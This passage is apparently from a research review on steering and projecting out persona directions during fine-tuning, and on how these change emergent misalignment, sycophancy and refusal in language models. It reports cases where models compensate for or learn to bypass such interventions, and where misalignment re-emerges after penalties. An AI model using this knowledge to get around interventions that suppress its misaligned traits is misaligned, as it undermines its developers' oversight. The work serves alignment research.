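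The controls mostly support the compensation account. Steering with random vectors of the same size left misalignment at 15.5% to 19.4%, below the unsteered rate in every run, so disturbing the activations doesn't by itself cause the rise. It is unclear why random steering lowered the rate. Misalignment also rose with the strength of the push away from the persona, in one run from 24.0% without steering to 37.8% at strength 2 and 51.2% at strength 4.

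Drake and Eberstadt also steered towards the persona while training on insecure code, and this produced no more misalignment than random steering. This result would be expected from compensation, but it is weak evidence because insecure code on its own hardly misaligns a Qwen model of this size.

After ordinary training on the medical data, a small move along the persona direction barely changed the 7B model's training loss. This fits the explanation less well but doesn't refute it. The persona may do little to help the model fit the advice, in which case it is not obvious why training would restore it. But the loss should also be flat if training has already found the best projection, as it is at 3 in the toy case. A more direct test would measure the steered model's projections with the steering switched off. If the explanation is right, they should be higher than those of a model that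 had the same fine-tuning without steering.

### Is the operation responsible?

Projection during training had the opposite result. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 32B model on insecure code with LoRA while projecting the persona direction out of a band of late layers. They then tested the model without the projection. Misalignment was 1.6%, compared with 4.75% after ordinary training and 4.4% when they projected out a random direction. The model still learned to write insecure code, and did so about as often as the random-direction control (8.0% against 10.4%). Each figure comes from a single training run.

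It is tempting to conclude that projection works during training and subtraction backfires. But the two experiments also differ in model size, training data and fine-tuning method:

| | Projection | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 32B | 7B |
| Training data | Insecure code | Bad medical advice |
| Weights trained | LoRA adapters | All |
| Misalignment | 4.75% → 1.6% | 24.2% → 49.7% |

Nadaf nevertheless attributes the reversal to the operation, because Drake and Eberstadt also projected the direction out of a medically misaligned model and misalignment fell. But they used a 32B model and projected after training, when the optimiser could no longer adjust the weights in response. We therefore can't infer from their result what projection would have done during the 7B fine-tune.

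Drake and Eberstadt argue that the training data matter more. In their view, removing the persona works when it is a shortcut for learning a covertly harmful task, such as writing insecure code, but can backfire when the data are openly harmful. To test the shortcut idea, they measured how the loss on insecure code changes along the persona direction before training. In the 32B model, moving towards the persona lowered the loss with a slope of −0.52, compared with −0.37 for secure code and about zero for a random direction, so the persona does seem to help that model fit insecure code.

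Nadaf's own results show that openly harmful data don't always make removal backfire, which weakens the other half of the argument. Nadaf projected out a persona subspace while a 14B model learned openly reckless financial advice, and the model gave no misaligned answers. Those runs used LoRA, though, and full fine-tuning may give a model more ways to compensate. The choice between projection and subtraction is the most plausible cause of the reversal, but this remains unproven. Running both in the same 7B medical fine-tune would settle most of the question.

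### Adding the bad trait on purpose

If training compensates for a subtraction, it should also compensate for an addition, so adding the trait's direction during fine-tuning should leave less of the trait afterwards. This is the idea behind preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced along with persona vectors. They add the trait's vector throughout training, so that fine-tuning shifts the weights less toward the trait, and then remove the vector for testing.

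*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* tests this with data that teach sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, fine-tuning raised trait scores to between 89% and 100%. These are the scores after training with the vector added at a coefficient of 3:

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

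The scores moved in the predicted direction, but most of the trait usually remained. The models must have learned much of it in ways that a constant push at one layer couldn't replace. The hallucination vector also had a side effect in Qwen2.5-7B, where the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, a much bigger change than in hallucination itself. That happened to be an improvement, but the sycophancy vector raised the same measure in Llama from 8.2% to 11.9%.

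Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) give a more general version of the argument in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They argue that steering towards a concept during training removes the incentive to learn it, while steering against the concept should make the model learn it more strongly. Their experiments supported the first claim. When they planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the training prompts, steering towards a trait during training substantially reduced how often the model showed it afterwards.

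The second half was harder to confirm. When Bhalla and colleagues used steering to strengthen refusal of harmful requests, it worked poorly, and the trained models responded less to the refusal vector than before. Some of the training data taught the model to comply with harmful requests, and they suggest that it learned to bypass the steering. A model can therefore compensate either by restoring in earlier layers what the edit removed or by no longer relying on it in later layers. Restoring it is useful only if it helps the model fit the data. A misaligned persona probably helps the model fit bad medical advice, but refusal doesn't help it fit data that reward compliance.

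### Why projection can push either way

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) developed the best-known form of projection during training, concept ablation fine-tuning. They fine-tune a model until it becomes misaligned, look for directions that changed, and choose those that seem related to misalignment. They then repeat the fine-tuning from the start with those directions projected out, and test the model without the projection. According to Drake and Eberstadt's summary, this cut the misalignment caused by training on insecure code roughly tenfold in a 32B Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24B Mistral model.

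Choosing the directions by hand is essential. Nadaf notes that projecting out the directions of greatest change without checking their meaning removed the misalignment but also destroyed performance on the intended task. Adding 100 harmless examples to the training data worked as well as the procedure, so the method is mainly useful when the data can't be changed.

During training, projection changes the activations and blocks the gradient along v. On average, it shifts activations along v by minus their mean projection, so when that mean is negative, projection works like preventative steering. Chen and colleagues suspected that this explained why projection worked against evil and sycophancy, because the original model's projections onto those directions were negative.

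The method's developers separated the two effects in follow-up experiments on their Qwen and Mistral models. In one version, they subtracted each token's projection but let the gradient through as if the subtracted amount were a constant. In another, they left the activations alone and blocked only the gradient. They also tried a constant push based on the mean projection over the training data. The two models gave opposite results:

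| Version | One model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the activations, let the gradient through | Nearly the full effect | No effect |
| Block the gradient only | Did not work | Most of the effect |
| Constant push that worked | Minus the mean projection | Plus the mean projection |

In the first model, a constant push in the same direction as the average ablation reduced misalignment. In the second, the push had to go the opposite way to reduce it, and full ablation evidently worked because it blocked the gradient. Both pushes had to be three to five times the mean projection to come close to the effect of full ablation, so the average push in an ordinary ablation is too small to explain all of that effect.

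By the logic of preventative steering, projection probably pushed the first model towards misalignment, and this helped because training compensated for the push. The developers had not confirmed this by steering the models at generation time.

The developers didn't think choosing zero mattered for the method's main purpose. Replacing the component with any constant stops the model from using differences along v, and so blocks the gradient equally well. But the constant affects what the rest of the model has to learn, and a bad choice could be counterproductive.

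### Training around a projection

Blocking the gradient along v doesn't stop a model from learning the same behaviour through other directions. For example, in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, removing or weakening the refusal direction in the weights of five models cut refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 6% on average. Fine-tuning the models on general instruction data then raised the refusal rate back to 61%, even though only about one example in a thousand was a refusal.

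Training restored at most 0.79% of the part of the weights that the edit had removed, so the models regained refusal almost entirely by other means. When they were trained with reinforcement learning instead, the average refusal rate stayed at 7%. That training probably put less pressure on them to refuse, because it gave them no refusals to imitate and only penalised some harmful answers.

A misaligned persona could return in the same way if the training data kept rewarding it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), whose work Nadaf reviews, penalised the internal features associated with misalignment during training, but misalignment re-emerged in a second pass through the data. Nadaf's projection remained effective through a second pass, possibly because it makes the direction unavailable to the model, whereas a penalty only discourages its use. Misalignment might still return despite the projection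 if training ran longer.

### What does not carry over to generation

The weights stay fixed during generation, so subtracting a persona direction then can't make the model learn more of the persona. The doubling of misalignment in the medical fine-tune is therefore no reason to avoid subtraction in a finished model. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* subtracted its vectors from the original models during generation, and trait scores fell from between 4% and 34% to below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89% except when the hallucination vector was subtracted from Llama, where it fell to 40%. Because the trait scores started low, this test was easier than repairing a fine-tuned model.

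Preventative steering doesn't carry over to generation for the same reason. Adding a bad trait's vector during training can produce a better model, but adding it during generation strengthens the trait. Blocking the gradient also has no equivalent at generation time. Directions that work well in concept ablation fine-tuning may therefore have little effect when an operator projects them out of a finished model.

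Projecting out a bad direction can push typical activations towards the bad trait during both fine-tuning and generation. During fine-tuning, the optimiser may compensate for the push and leave a better model, but nothing corrects it during generation. If an operator keeps training a model with the steering switched on, the optimiser may compensate there too, so subtraction may teach the model the persona it is meant to suppress.
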